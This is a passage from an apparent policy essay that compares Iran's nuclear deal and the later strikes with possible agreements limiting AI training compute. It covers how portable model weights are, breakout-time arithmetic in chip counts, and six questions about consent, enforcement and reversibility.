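or eight lorries' worth by weight. Once they arrive, they can run in any building with enough electricity and cooling, whereas centrifuges need a purpose-built hall and careful assembly into cascades. An owner who expected an attack could spread the chips over a dozen ordinary sites. That would slow training, but it would also take the chips out of sight of satellites. Iran may be adapting in its own way. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild the centrifuge programme.

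The missing uranium is the most discouraging part of the comparison with AI, because a trained model can also outlast the machines that made it. Iran kept the product of years of enrichment even after it lost the machines that did it. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, likewise preserve the results of all the computing used to train it. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Bombing the data centre would not destroy copies stored elsewhere.

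Uranium can't be copied, so if inspectors weighed the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium Iran had and saw it diluted, that would largely settle the question of Iran's stockpile. No inspector could confirm that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. Attacking a training cluster is therefore much more useful before the run has produced anything valuable than after, which puts pressure on governments to attack early and on weak evidence.

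Inspection would also be harder, because chips leave no residue that shows what they computed. Uranium enrichment does leave traces, and in early 2023 IAEA inspectors learned from dust at Fordow that some uranium there had been enriched to nearly 84%.

Time is an even bigger problem. The deal with Iran worked by keeping the breakout time near a year, and the same sum is possible for chips. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP and that chips run at 40% utilisation. To keep a country a full year away from such a model, an agreement would have to limit it to

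10²⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 8,000 H100s.

If the danger begins at 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 80. Colossus 2, with just over a million H100-equivalents, could complete the larger run in about three days. If its owner expelled the inspectors, the run would finish three weeks before the 24-day deadline for resolving a dispute over access.

So inspectors alone can't provide the year of warning they provided in Iran unless countries give up nearly all their large clusters. An agreement that lets data centres stay open needs a restriction that takes a long time to undo, such as the slow cables in MIRI's draft or a lock inside the chip. Even then, the warning would last only as long as it takes to replace the cables or break the lock, which might be weeks.

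Giving up the clusters would also be far more disruptive than Iran's concessions were. Iran had one nuclear power station, which ran on Russian fuel, so it could shut down two-thirds of its centrifuges without losing any electricity. Hospitals, banks and a billion ordinary users depend on AI data centres, whose owners would resist a limit of 8,000 chips much harder than Iran's atomic agency resisted a limit of 5,060 centrifuges.

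### The six questions

1. Who agreed to it? Iran agreed to the deal, though under heavy sanctions. It had agreed to basic inspection decades earlier, when it joined the NPT. It agreed to neither the sabotage nor the bombing.

2. Who decides that somebody has broken a rule? Inspectors reported and a board voted, and their finding of June 2025 was about missing cooperation, not a bomb. The attackers went further on their own judgement. American intelligence chiefs had told Congress that March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

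3. Who acts? Under the deal Iran dismantled its own centrifuges while inspectors watched. Foreign agents and air forces did the rest, and the inspectors had to stop work when the bombing started.

4. Could one actor do it alone? Israel started the bombing of 2025 alone but lacked the heaviest American bombs, which were the best hope of reaching Fordow. One government could also wreck the agreed route alone, as the United States did in 2018.

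5. Does it reach those who refused? Force did, but it reached the buildings better than the uranium. It has also never reached North Korea's bombs in the same way, because North Korea can retaliate.

6. Can it be undone? Iran reversed its side of the deal within a few years, which was the deal's great weakness. The centrifuges lost in 2025 are gone, but so is the record of where everything was, and the IAEA has said that it will never be able to restore the part covering centrifuge production.
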